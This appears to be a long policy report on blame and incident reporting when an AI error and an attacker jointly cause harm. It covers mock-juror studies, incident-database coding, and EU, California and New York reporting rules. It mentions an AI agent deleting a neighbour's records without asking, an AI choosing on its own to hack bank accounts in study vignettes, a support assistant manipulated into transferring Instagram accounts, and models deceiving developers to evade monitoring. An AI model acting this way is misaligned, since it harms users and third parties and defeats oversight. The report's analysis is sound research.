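An AI system can't be assigned a share of the fault, because it is not a legal person and has no money. Companies have occasionally argued otherwise. Air Canada, for example, described its chatbot as a "separate legal entity" after the chatbot promised a passenger a discount (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*), but the airline lost the case. Jurors may still feel that the AI is to blame, and verdict forms don't show how that feeling affects the way they divide the fault.

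Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 199 American adults, recruited online, who acted as mock jurors. The researchers first taught them a simplified version of the test for negligence. Each participant then judged two of four invented cases:

- A fan uses several tools, one of them an AI system, to make fake recordings of an influencer pretending to be a kidnap victim. A scammer plays one to her husband, who pays $100,000.
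- A man passes on an AI system's diet plan to a friend and suggests fasting as well. The friend, who has a kidney condition, ignores the plan's advice to see a doctor and ends up in hospital.
- An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces parts of it for strangers.
- A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deletes a neighbour's business records from their shared server without asking.

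In the first phase, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. In the second, they learned that the AI could not bear fault and divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, they learned the rules for converting their percentages into money, and a calculator showed them the result as they typed.

About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case, most often in those of the leaked novel and the deleted records, where the AI's output or action had clearly contributed to the harm. The extent to which participants saw everyday AI systems as having minds made little difference.

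The researchers measured in two ways where this blame went once the AI was off the list. In the leaked novel case, three participants gave the same first answer: 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. Their second answers show how the measures differ.

| | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% |
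| Third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first participant gave all of the AI's 15% to the deployer. The second divided it among the remaining parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third raised the victim's and the user's shares and lowered the deployer's, even though the deployer had built the AI. If the deployer should absorb all the AI's blame, the second and third participants both wrongly shifted some of it to others. If proportional division is fair, only the third did. Under several liability, the deployer would pay $55,000 of a $100,000 loss by the first participant's division and $30,000 by the third's.

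Among all the answers that had blamed the AI, blame shifted to the victim, the user or both in 73% by the stricter measure and 27% by the more lenient one. The lower figure is better evidence of a problem, because a juror who raises everyone's share in proportion has not changed their view of how the people compare. It is also unclear how much of the shift came from removing the AI, because no group repeated the first task with the AI still on the list. Some participants may simply have changed their minds.

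Participants also answered questions about whether each party had helped to cause the harm, had an obligation to prevent it and could have prevented it. Among parties that had contributed unintentionally, the one with more of these factors against it received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. But when a participant's answers about two parties were identical, the parties' shares of fault were within ten percentage points of each other ($10,000 in the $100,000 example) only 37% of the time. Jurors may therefore be fairly consistent about who was more at fault but much less consistent about how much more.

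Participants rarely adjusted their findings to change who got paid. After learning about a rule with a sharp threshold, such as contributory negligence, they moved a party across that threshold in 10 of 258 answers. Participants who learned only rules without thresholds crossed the same lines in 3 of 131 answers. Across all the rules, the estimated shift was small, at 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favour. None of the participants who crossed a threshold and explained why mentioned the money. One lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the claim, and gave the same reasons as before.

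Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable. This would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim alone, as it did in 24% of the answers that had blamed the AI.

The study covers only unintentional wrongs. The kidnapping case includes a scammer, whom the police never find, but participants could not assign the scammer any of the loss and had to divide all of it among people who had not meant to cause it. The experiment therefore can't show how much fault jurors would put on an attacker, or whether an attacker's presence would reduce the blame they put on the company. The proposed rule also covers only harm that two or more parties cause unintentionally, so it would not by itself make a deployer pay for an attacker.

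### Autonomy, malice and the developer

A second set of experiments does include a malicious person. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies in which British and American participants read versions of a story about an AI system that hacks into bank accounts. Participants rated how far each party had caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the result. Each rating had its own scale from 0 to 100, so the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, and nobody had to divide a sum of money.

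In the first study, with 50 participants, a user asked the AI to make money and the AI chose on its own to hack. On average, participants rated the AI as more of a cause than the user (80 to 42) and more to blame (78 to 45).

The second study varied the AI's autonomy:

| What the AI decided for itself | Causal rating: user | Causal rating: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the user ordered it to hack the accounts) | 82 | 62 |
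| The method | 51 | 80 |
| The goal and the method | 48 | 78 |

When the user ordered the theft and the AI carried it out, participants rated the user as the greater cause. The gap in blame was wider, at 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the AI chose the method, participants rated it above the user, but letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. A defendant whose AI agent misbehaved by itself might therefore gain some sympathy from a jury by stressing the agent's independence, so a judge has good reason to explain that the agent cannot share the fault.

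The third study swapped the roles, with the AI giving the instruction and a person doing the hacking. Participants rated the person as the greater cause in both versions. When the AI had only told the person to make money, the person scored above 90 and the AI below 30. People seem less willing to accept an AI's instruction as an excuse than an AI's independent decision.

The fourth study, with about 160 participants, added the AI's developer. In the version with a malicious user, the developer had discovered in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other version, the user meant no harm and the developer had skipped the tests. Adding the developer lowered participants' ratings of the user, more clearly when the user was innocent, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. Participants rated the developer about the same whether it had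 ignored its test results or never run the tests.

The fifth study described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. This cut the innocent user's causal rating from 51 to 25, although the user's actions were the same. A malicious user's rating barely fell. Companies may benefit from describing their systems as separate parts, as Meta did with its "separate code path", but the experiment tested this only for users, not developers or deployers.

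The version of the fourth study with a malicious user is the closest of these to a compound incident. Participants rated the user and the developer as causes to about the same degree, with no significant difference. They blamed the user more but thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm. A verdict form has room for only one percentage per party, so a juror who held all three views would have to decide how much each should count.

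## How incident databases record the cause

Like jurors filling in a verdict form, people who record AI incidents in public databases have to fit a complicated event into a few fixed fields. Policymakers and journalists then count the entries to judge whether AI does more harm by failing or by working well for criminals. An incident caused by both an AI error and an attacker could count towards either total.

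### What the AI Incident Database collects

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI, mostly news articles, to help prevent similar incidents. Its editors group reports about the same event into a single numbered entry. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, counted more than 750 entries based on over 3,000 reports. By late 2026, entry numbers had passed 1,800.

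The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026; current version dated 1 October) requires an incident to be a specific event with an identifiable AI system, adequate evidence, and harm or a near miss. The AI system must also have contributed to the harm. Editors check this by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

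This is a practical version of the but-for test, applied to the AI system whether or not it made an error, so an entry in the database is not evidence that an AI system went wrong. The voice-cloning scam meets the test even though the tool worked correctly. The PocketOS deletion also meets it, although there was no attack.

Editors call a system that passes the test "implicated". Atherton and McGregor warn that the label does not mean the system was solely responsible, that its developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a technical defect. An entry covers only the weakest sense of "responsible" that Porter and colleagues distinguish, which is having been a cause.

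The guide also defines an AI system broadly. The system can include databases, fixed rules and human operators as well as a model, and one of the guide's examples is a chatbot with authority to change account credentials. By this definition, Meta's recovery code was part of the AI system, so the company's point about a "separate code path" doesn't affect whether the Instagram hijackings belong in the database.

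Editors classify a danger that has not yet hurt anyone as an "issue" rather than an incident. A researcher's demonstration of an attack is normally an issue too. The near miss at Softjourn would probably count as an incident, because the malware was real and a person outside the AI system stopped the installation. Eriksen's discovery of an invented name in 237 projects would probably be an issue, since he registered the name before any attacker did.

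By this standard, the AI Incident Database's main entry on invented packages, *Incident 731*, is doubtful. Its title refers to "Potential Malware", and it lists Alibaba among the parties harmed, but the only package it describes in detail is a harmless one that Bar Lanyado registered as an experiment. The entry is older than the current guide, which lets editors leave old records alone until someone has a reason to revise them.

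The OECD's separate monitor, which classifies news reports automatically, has a similar problem. The title of the OECD's *AI Hallucinations Exploited to Spread Malware* (2025) implies that attacks have happened, but according to its summary, malicious actors "may exploit" the errors.

### Misuse, failure and security

Atherton and McGregor suggest looking at incidents in three ways. In misuse, somebody intentionally uses AI to cause harm, even if the tool works as designed. In a failure, the system does something harmful that departs from its task or reasonable expectations. In a security incident, an attacker exploits a vulnerability or unsafe permissions. Their example is a support chatbot that someone manipulates into transferring control of an account, which is almost exactly what happened at Instagram.

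These categories overlap, and the guide treats them as aids to analysis. The Instagram hijackings fit all three. Security is the closest match for a compound incident, but it is somewhat broader because it also includes attacks that exploit unsafe permissions while the system does exactly what its owner told it to do.

Letting the categories overlap is more accurate than forcing a choice between them. However, the entry form has no field for the three categories, so a researcher cannot simply look up how many incidents involved both a failure and an attack.

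### Attackers listed as deployers

The form has fields for the developer, the deployer, the parties harmed and the systems involved. The guide defines a deployer as anyone who selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used the system, and includes attackers among the typical examples. An editor who listed hackers as deployers of Meta's chatbot, alongside Meta and Instagram, was following the guide.

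The deployer field consequently mixes people who had very different kinds of control. The AI Incident Database's *hackers* page lists several incidents in which hackers were deployers:

- In July 2026, suspected China-linked hackers reportedly used AI agents to break into Taiwanese government systems. They ran the agents themselves, so they were deployers in the ordinary sense as well as attackers.
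- In October 2026, attackers used a compromised internal AI tool during a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that affected about $6.34 billion. The tool belonged to the exchange, which has not disclosed exactly how they exploited it.

The Instagram hijackers had less control than either group. They typed requests into an assistant that Meta had set up and given its powers.

The deployer field sometimes leaves out the company that ran the system. Incident 731 lists OpenAI and Google only as developers, although both also offer their models to the public as services. It lists Lanyado and the programmers who used the AI's suggestions as deployers, and lists the programmers again among the parties harmed.

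Anyone who counts deployers to find out which companies run dangerous systems will also count criminals, researchers and victims. Searching for "hackers" won't find all the attackers, because editors use many labels for them. The entry on the Taiwanese intrusion has at least five deployer labels, including "threat actors" and "agentic threat actors". Atherton and McGregor caution that a high count for a company does not measure its culpability, and that merging two labels can change the totals without any new incident.

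### One main cause or several technical ones

Outside researchers have added their own classifications to entries in the AI Incident Database. According to the database's *List of taxonomies*, the contributors, not the database, are responsible for these classifications. Two of the classifications deal with causes.

The first comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from AI. Its causal taxonomy has three fields, and each takes a single value:

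- Entity: AI, human or other.
- Intent: intentional, unintentional or other.
- Timing: before deployment, after deployment or other.

The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines an incident's entity as whichever one is "presented as the main cause", so the classification depends on how journalists described the event. The person classifying an incident also has to choose between two causes when the harm needed both. They can choose "other" for ambiguous cases, but only 8 of the 988 incidents counted on that page are classified this way.

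A language model did the coding. It named AI as the main cause of 699 incidents and humans as the main cause of 281, and it classified 416 as intentional. Even if all 281 human incidents and all 8 "other" ones were intentional, that would leave

416 − 281 − 8 = 127

In at least 127 incidents, the model classified the harm as intentional but labeled AI as the main cause. In some of these, a person may have intended the harm and the AI caused it, but the three fields do not show how many.

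The second scheme, Goals, Methods and Failures, records what a system was for, how its makers built it and which technical faults led to the harm. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) present it in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. Coders mark each fault as "known" or "potential", because outsiders rarely know exactly what went wrong. In the first 41 incidents, they recorded an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident, and just over half of all their classifications were "potential".

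This scheme fits the engineers' view that accidents have many causes, but it covers only technical ones. It has no category for an attacker's decision or a manager's decision to give a chatbot too much power. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledged that safety also depends on how organisations work and planned to add other perspectives. Classifying incidents by hand is also slow, and Paeth and colleagues found that only 188 had been classified this way by 2024.

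Incident 731 has a machine-made MIT coding, the Instagram entry has none, and neither has been coded under the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme. The other codings in this table apply each scheme's definitions to the known facts.

| Scheme | Instagram hijackings | Invented packages (Incident 731) | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database's role fields | Deployers: Meta, Instagram and hackers | Deployers: programmers using AI suggestions, and Lanyado | Who gave the system its powers and who abused them |
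| Guide's three categories | Misuse, failure and security | Failure, plus security if an attacker registers the name | How much each part contributed |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Three defensible answers | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Every cause but one |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Customer support; language model; missing email check | Writing code; language model; invented names | The attacker and the companies' decisions |

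The Instagram incident can be classified in three ways under the MIT taxonomy, depending on which cause the coder considers the main one. The hijackers' crime would be classified as human, intentional and after deployment. The programming bug would be human, unintentional and before deployment, because the taxonomy's definition of timing gives coding errors as an example of a pre-deployment problem. The assistant's act of sending the link would be AI, unintentional and after deployment.

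The MIT coding of Incident 731 is reasonable for a harmless experiment. But if a criminal had registered the package and infected thousands of computers, a coder who kept the same values would leave out the crime, and one who switched to "human, intentional" would leave out the model's error. The scheme also sorts incidents by type of risk and places this one under misinformation, where someone studying software security might not look.

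Databases could fix most of this by adding two fields, one for whether the system made an error and one for whether somebody deliberately exploited it, each with the options yes, no and unknown. Entries marked "yes" in both fields would be compound incidents. Many entries would have to stay at "unknown" because news reports often don't explain what went wrong inside a system, but the database would at least show where information is missing.

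### Figures from MIT's tracker

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the source of the best-known statistics on misuse, uses a language model to classify every entry in the AI Incident Database. An earlier version attributed 35% of all incidents, and 57% of those reported in 2025, to malicious actors, and classified 51% of all incidents as intentional.

The 57% figure is not in the current tracker's summary. The MIT AI Risk Repository still ranks malicious actors as the largest category, followed by failures and limitations of AI systems, and classifies about half of all incidents as intentional. The 57% figure therefore probably comes from an older version of the tracker.

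Other results changed between versions. The share of incidents that would count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act fell from 35% to 26%. The MIT AI Risk Repository previously reported that false or misleading information had made up a growing share of incidents since 2022, but its current summary omits this finding. New incidents may explain these changes, or the researchers may have changed how the model classifies old ones.

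In both versions, the MIT AI Risk Repository reports that fraud and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to unreliable or inadequate systems fell. The share classified as intentional also rose each year, as did the share classified as mainly caused by humans.

The MIT researchers describe their results as indicative. They report that their model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, but they had not yet published the supporting article. Even a perfect classifier would depend on which incidents journalists cover. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, quotes Atherton, one of the database's editors, as saying that news reports capture only "a fraction" of the harm people experience and that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media interest.

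News coverage also affects which companies appear in the entries. According to Booth, more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. Atherton explained that when a scam circulates on Facebook, reports mention Meta but usually not the tool used to make the scam. Because toolmakers are often harder to identify than platforms, these toolmakers are probably undercounted.

### Identifying the parties again from the articles

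Researchers can go back to the original articles to find out which companies were involved, as Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) did in *Whose Risks Count?*, published in November. They combined the AI Incident Database with two other collections, one of them the OECD's, and identified 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

They replaced the databases' labels for the parties with their own, and cited the Instagram entry, which lists the hackers as deployers, as an example of how the two differ. They followed the definitions in the EU's AI Act, under which a "provider" is roughly a developer and someone who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each record and its articles and had to support every label with a quotation. It labelled Meta as both provider and deployer in the hijackings and gave the hackers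 neither role.

Deployers were still the hardest parties to identify. The researchers had a second model code a sample of the incidents and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Over three runs, kappa was between 0.86 and 0.92 for providers but between 0.66 and 0.84 for deployers. A clear definition kept hackers out of the deployer category, but some uncertainty remained about who was running a system.

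The study mainly examined whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose significant risks in their filings. Of the incidents studied, 1,901 involved a company that had filed both before and after the event. In half of these, the company did not mention that type of risk in either filing. Filings covered 67% of system failures, but only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation. Companies themselves reported just 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

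Companies were also more likely to have disclosed the relevant type of risk before an incident when they had only provided the system (58% of incidents) than when they had only deployed it (24%). Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about faulty products, which can miss problems specific to AI.

Meta had warned investors in January 2026 about "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents", so the study counts the hijackings as a disclosed type of risk. Meta changed the wording in its next filing but added nothing specific about security weaknesses in AI. An investor who read both filings would have learned that such attacks were possible, but not that one had already happened.

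The study's "system failures" category includes attacks on AI systems as well as ordinary errors, and the Instagram hijackings fall into it. Someone who read only the headline result could assume all these failures were accidents. Other researchers might reasonably have classed the hijackings as misuse.

The 1,901 incidents are also a poor guide to how common misuse is. Misuse made up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901, because misuse reports often named no company that had provided or deployed the AI. This was true of 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents. Requiring a named, registered company removed most of the deepfake scams and left a sample with a far higher share of system failures.

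A smaller study, *Who Is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan et al., 2025), paid more attention to what organisations had done wrong. It analysed 202 incidents involving privacy and ethics, and recorded causes and responsible parties separately. It traced many of the incidents to poor decisions by organisations and failures to comply with the law, and found that AI developers and the organisations using their systems rarely reported incidents themselves.

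The MIT taxonomy would record such a decision only as "human", and Goals, Methods and Failures would leave it out. The study's proportions can't be applied to AI incidents in general, because a sample of privacy and ethics cases is bound to contain many breaches of privacy law. But the study shows that researchers can record an organisation's decisions if their scheme includes a category for them.

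### Whether misuse is really overtaking failure

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) found malicious intent in 8 of the 92 incidents then in the database, or about 9%. Its definition was broad, since in two of the eight the supposedly malicious party was an AI system whose goals conflicted with someone else's. MIT's figure for 2025 is much higher, at 57%.

Coding choices alone are unlikely to explain a rise of 48 points. Suppose that of 100 incidents, 45 are pure misuse, 45 are pure failures and 10 are compound. The share of misuse is 45% if the coder counts the compound incidents as failures and 55% if they count as misuse. The difference can't exceed the share of compound incidents, which is 10 points here. For coding choices to produce the whole rise, nearly half of all incidents would have to be compound.

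Most incidents that MIT's tracker attributes to malicious actors probably did not also involve an AI error. In the earlier version of the tracker, 329 of the 426 such incidents involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and the most common purpose of the AI systems in the database was making deepfake videos. In most deepfake scams, the tool works as its maker intended. The claim that deliberate misuse makes up a much larger share of reported incidents than it did in 2021 therefore still holds.

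Smaller changes, such as a shift of a few percentage points from one year to the next, are less reliable because they could come from a new version of the classifier or a change in how editors divide events into entries. The hijackings at Meta, which affected up to 20,225 people, have one entry, while ten deepfake scams with different victims could have ten. Paeth and colleagues describe this as a general problem for incident databases, because the same system can harm many people in the same way. The current guide lets editors record a whole campaign and some of the events within it as separate incidents if each is useful and well documented.

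The share of incidents recorded as failures can fall while the number of failures rises. If a database recorded 60 failures among 100 incidents one year and 90 among 300 a few years later, the share would drop from 60% to 30% even though the number of failures grew by half. The counts also don't measure the risk per use of AI, because nobody divides them by the amount of use.

We can also learn little about compound incidents from the trend. Much of the rise in misuse comes from fraud using AI tools that work correctly, and that fraud could continue even if attackers never exploited another AI error. Attacks on faulty assistants could also become common without changing the totals much, because coders would divide them among the categories for security, fraud, misinformation and system failure.

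## What must be reported, and what follows a report

Incident databases mostly contain what journalists have noticed. A legal duty to report could fill many of the gaps, but the legislature would have to define what counts as an AI system causing harm. If a company must report any harm that would not have happened without its system's error, it must report incidents that an attacker also helped cause. If the duty covers only harm the AI caused without human direction, the company can cite the attacker's involvement as a reason not to report.

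The EU, California and New York have passed reporting rules for AI. The EU's rules apply to "providers", which roughly means developers. California and New York regulate "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

| Rule | Who reports | Who receives the report | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
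| EU AI Act, Article 55, and its code of practice | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | AI Office | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

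These periods all start when the company learns of the incident. Meta discovered the Instagram hijackings 44 days after the date it gives for the breach, so none of the deadlines would have exposed the attacks sooner.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Under Article 3(49) of the act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, the provider must report the incident as soon as it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link".

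The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses a but-for test to link a malfunction to harm, though it is enough that the harm would probably not have occurred without the malfunction. The link can also be indirect. In one of the draft's four examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on it, and the patient receives the wrong treatment. In the others, a doctor, a lender or an employer likewise relies on a wrong output. None of the four involves someone deliberately exploiting the error, though under the but-for test alone, an attacker's involvement would not change the result.

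The draft then narrows the causation test to cases where people used the system for its intended purpose or in a "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and where the incident was not due to "unexpected use" or to users' unexpected errors. The act defines foreseeable misuse by what people can be expected to do, so a thief's request may qualify. Whether a company has to report an incident caused by both an AI error and an attacker would therefore depend on how predictable the attack was.

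A company could read the draft as requiring it to report familiar kinds of attack but not the first attack of a new kind. That reading could defeat part of the rule's purpose, because the Commission wants the reports to serve as an early warning system, and authorities most need warning of attacks that nobody expected.

Meta would not have had to report the hijackings under Article 73, because its assistant was almost certainly not a high-risk system. Stand-alone high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a product, but a 2026 amendment excludes systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects of user assistance" (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

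Even for a high-risk system, the harm might not be of a type that must be reported. The draft says damage to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price, but a free account has no purchase price. Protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, but the draft covers only infringements that significantly interfere with such rights "on a large scale". The public figure of 20,225 affected people is not broken down by country, so people outside Meta can't tell how many were in Europe.

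### When the European duty starts

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

Article 73's start date is less clear. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, delays the sections that classify high-risk systems and set requirements for them, but does not mention Article 73. In September, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page still gave the start date as 2 August 2026. Most likely, the duty formally exists but has no high-risk systems to apply to until December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly.

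The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If an AI system is part of a very large online platform, such as Instagram, its provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which then informs the national authority where the provider or its representative is based. A company like Meta would therefore not have to report the same incident separately in every country where it happened.

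A provider must also investigate the incident. It must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes. Under the draft guidance, such alterations include software updates, configuration changes and changes to log files.

That is awkward during an attack. Meta disabled its assistant the day it discovered the exploitation, and more people could have lost their accounts if it had waited. But the rule only requires a provider to notify the authority, not to get its permission, so the provider can save a copy of the system and its logs, send the notice and switch the system off within the hour.

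### Reports about general-purpose models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it.

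The deadlines in the table come from a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that follow the code also describe the chain of events, the model outputs that led to the harm, the inputs that produced them, and any failure or circumvention of safeguards. This suits compound incidents well, because a company can report both that a safeguard failed and that somebody deliberately got around it. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

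Meta refused to sign the code, but Article 55 still applies to it if it provides a model of this kind. Its duty to report the hijackings would depend on what the model contributed. If the assistant's model only passed on a request and ordinary code failed to check it, Meta could argue that the model did not cause the harm. That argument is weaker under a but-for test, because the attackers reached the faulty code through the assistant. Meta could reply that any other route to the same code would have worked as well.

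### California and New York

SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) divides into four kinds:

- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if this results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
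- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The hijackers valued their haul at a little over half a million dollars, about 0.05% of the property damage threshold, so Meta would have had nothing to report under the law.

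The causal wording could exclude much larger compound incidents. Unless the model helps with weapons or escapes control, a catastrophic risk must involve a cyberattack or serious crim​e that the model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attacker who directs the model step by step arguably provides that supervision. A developer could then argue that the event was an ordinary crime, even if a serious model error made it possible.

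The law also excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute", but it does not define "materially". Meta's explanation of the hijackings, that its tool worked and a "separate code path" failed, is close to what a developer would have to argue to use this exclusion. The argument would fail if giving strangers a way to reach the faulty code counted as a material contribution. It would count under the but-for test, which suggests that legislators wanted to require a stronger causal link.

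New York has adopted nearly the same definitions as California. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the 2025 text, including its clause on intervening human actors, and replaced it with a version close to California's. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it cannot wait until it has settled the cause. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, whereas California caps them at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

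Both states treat a model that acts on its own more strictly than one that an attacker exploits. Developers may have to report a model that deceives them even if nobody has been hurt, but they generally don't have to report a model exploited by an attacker until somebody has been injured or the losses are enormous.

### How the scale of the hijackings became public

Because of state data-breach laws, the public learned how many Instagram accounts were affected. These American laws require companies to notify people, and often the attorney general, when an outsider may have obtained certain personal information. Meta told Nebraska that 37 of the state's residents were potentially affected, and the Maine Attorney General published the overall total.

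Under data-breach law, the duty to report depends very little on what caused the breach. The company has to establish whose data was exposed, whether by an attacker, a bug or both. European data protection law similarly defines a personal data breach to include accidental as well as unlawful disclosure, and it normally gives companies 72 hours to notify the regulator. A company therefore can't avoid reporting by blaming the attacker or by saying that the AI worked properly.

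But such reports explain little. Maine's form has fields for the number of people, the dates and the type of notice, but none for whether an AI system was involved. Its standard descriptions of a breach include hacking and inadvertent disclosure. The hijackings involved some of both, and Meta chose "Other". Only the letter Meta attached to the form mentions the AI tool and the bug.

Breach law also doesn't cover AI incidents that don't expose personal data. If an attacker persuaded a support assistant to cancel thousands of orders, customers might be harmed without any reportable breach. Even when a breach is reportable, the company that has to give notice may be unable to correct the error. If a coding model recommends a malicious package that then steals a firm's customer records, the firm has to notify its customers, but the model's developer may never hear about it.

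### Aviation's separation of safety from blame

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that aviation inspired the AI Incident Database. Shared accident records get much of the credit for making commercial flying safer. But those records come from specialist investigators with access to the evidence, and AI databases have no such investigators.

The international convention on civil aviation also separates safety from blame by limiting accident inquiries to preventing further accidents and requiring separate proceedings to establish blame. Courts and regulators can still punish people, but they have to make their own case. The rules also restrict the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements outside the inquiry, though a national authority may release them if it decides the benefit outweighs the damage to future investigations.

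Investigators who suspect sabotage or a hijacking must inform the security authorities. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board hands the lead to the FBI if the attorney general determines that a crime may have caused the accident, but it may continue its own investigation.

A compound incident always includes a deliberate act, so a similar rule for AI would often put the police in charge. The police mainly want to identify the attacker, so if they led every such investigation and the safety inquiry stopped, perhaps nobody would examine the missing check, the assistant's permissions or the six weeks without an alarm.

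In aviation, a safety inquiry can run alongside a criminal one, and it is useful even when the crash was deliberate. In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. A prosecutor in Marseille investigated the crime while France's air accident agency investigated safety. The agency examined why doctors who had treated the co-pilot had not told the authorities about his mental illness, and recommended clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality. It also considered the reinforced cockpit door, which airlines had introduced to keep attackers out.

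The same arrangement would be harder to run for AI. The two inquiries would need the same evidence, since a chat log can prove the attacker's crime and reveal the system's error. Prosecutors may want to keep this evidence secret until a trial, but other companies need to know about the weakness at once. Aviation inquiries also depend on frank witnesses, mainly crews and engineers. In a compound incident, the attacker may know the most about how the error was discovered, and has every reason to stay silent.

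AI accidents also have no standing body of investigators like those for aircraft accidents. The Cyber Safety Review Board did similar work on the Microsoft intrusion, but the US government dismissed its members in January 2025.

The separation can therefore work for a compound incident if the police and the safety investigators proceed in parallel under an agreement on evidence. A rule that transfers the whole case as soon as somebody suspects a crime would work badly, because the safety investigators would stop looking for causes other than the attack.

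### Candour and liability

A company that reports an incident honestly may help the victims sue it. By reporting under Article 73, the company implies that a causal link between its system and the incident is at least reasonably likely, and a causal link is one of the things a claimant has to prove. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to describe the attacker at length and its own system briefly, or to avoid investigating too closely.

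The mildest remedy is to state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission does this for general-purpose models, according to act legal. But such a statement does not stop a claimant from using the facts in the report.

New York reassures companies in a different way, because its act still lets large frontier developers blame someone else for the harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, observe that companies can qualify their liability by distinguishing what they controlled from what third parties did. In a compound incident, that may encourage them to report, but it may also fill the reports with arguments about the attacker, so officials who read only those reports would learn more about the attacker than about the AI error.

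California and New York both exempt critical safety incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and keeps attackers from learning about unrepaired weaknesses, but it also hides the information from victims, independent researchers and other companies with the same weakness. If Meta had disclosed the hijackings only under rules like these, the public might never have seen the figure of 20,225. Officials could reduce the problem by publishing each report after a fixed period that gives the company time to make repairs.

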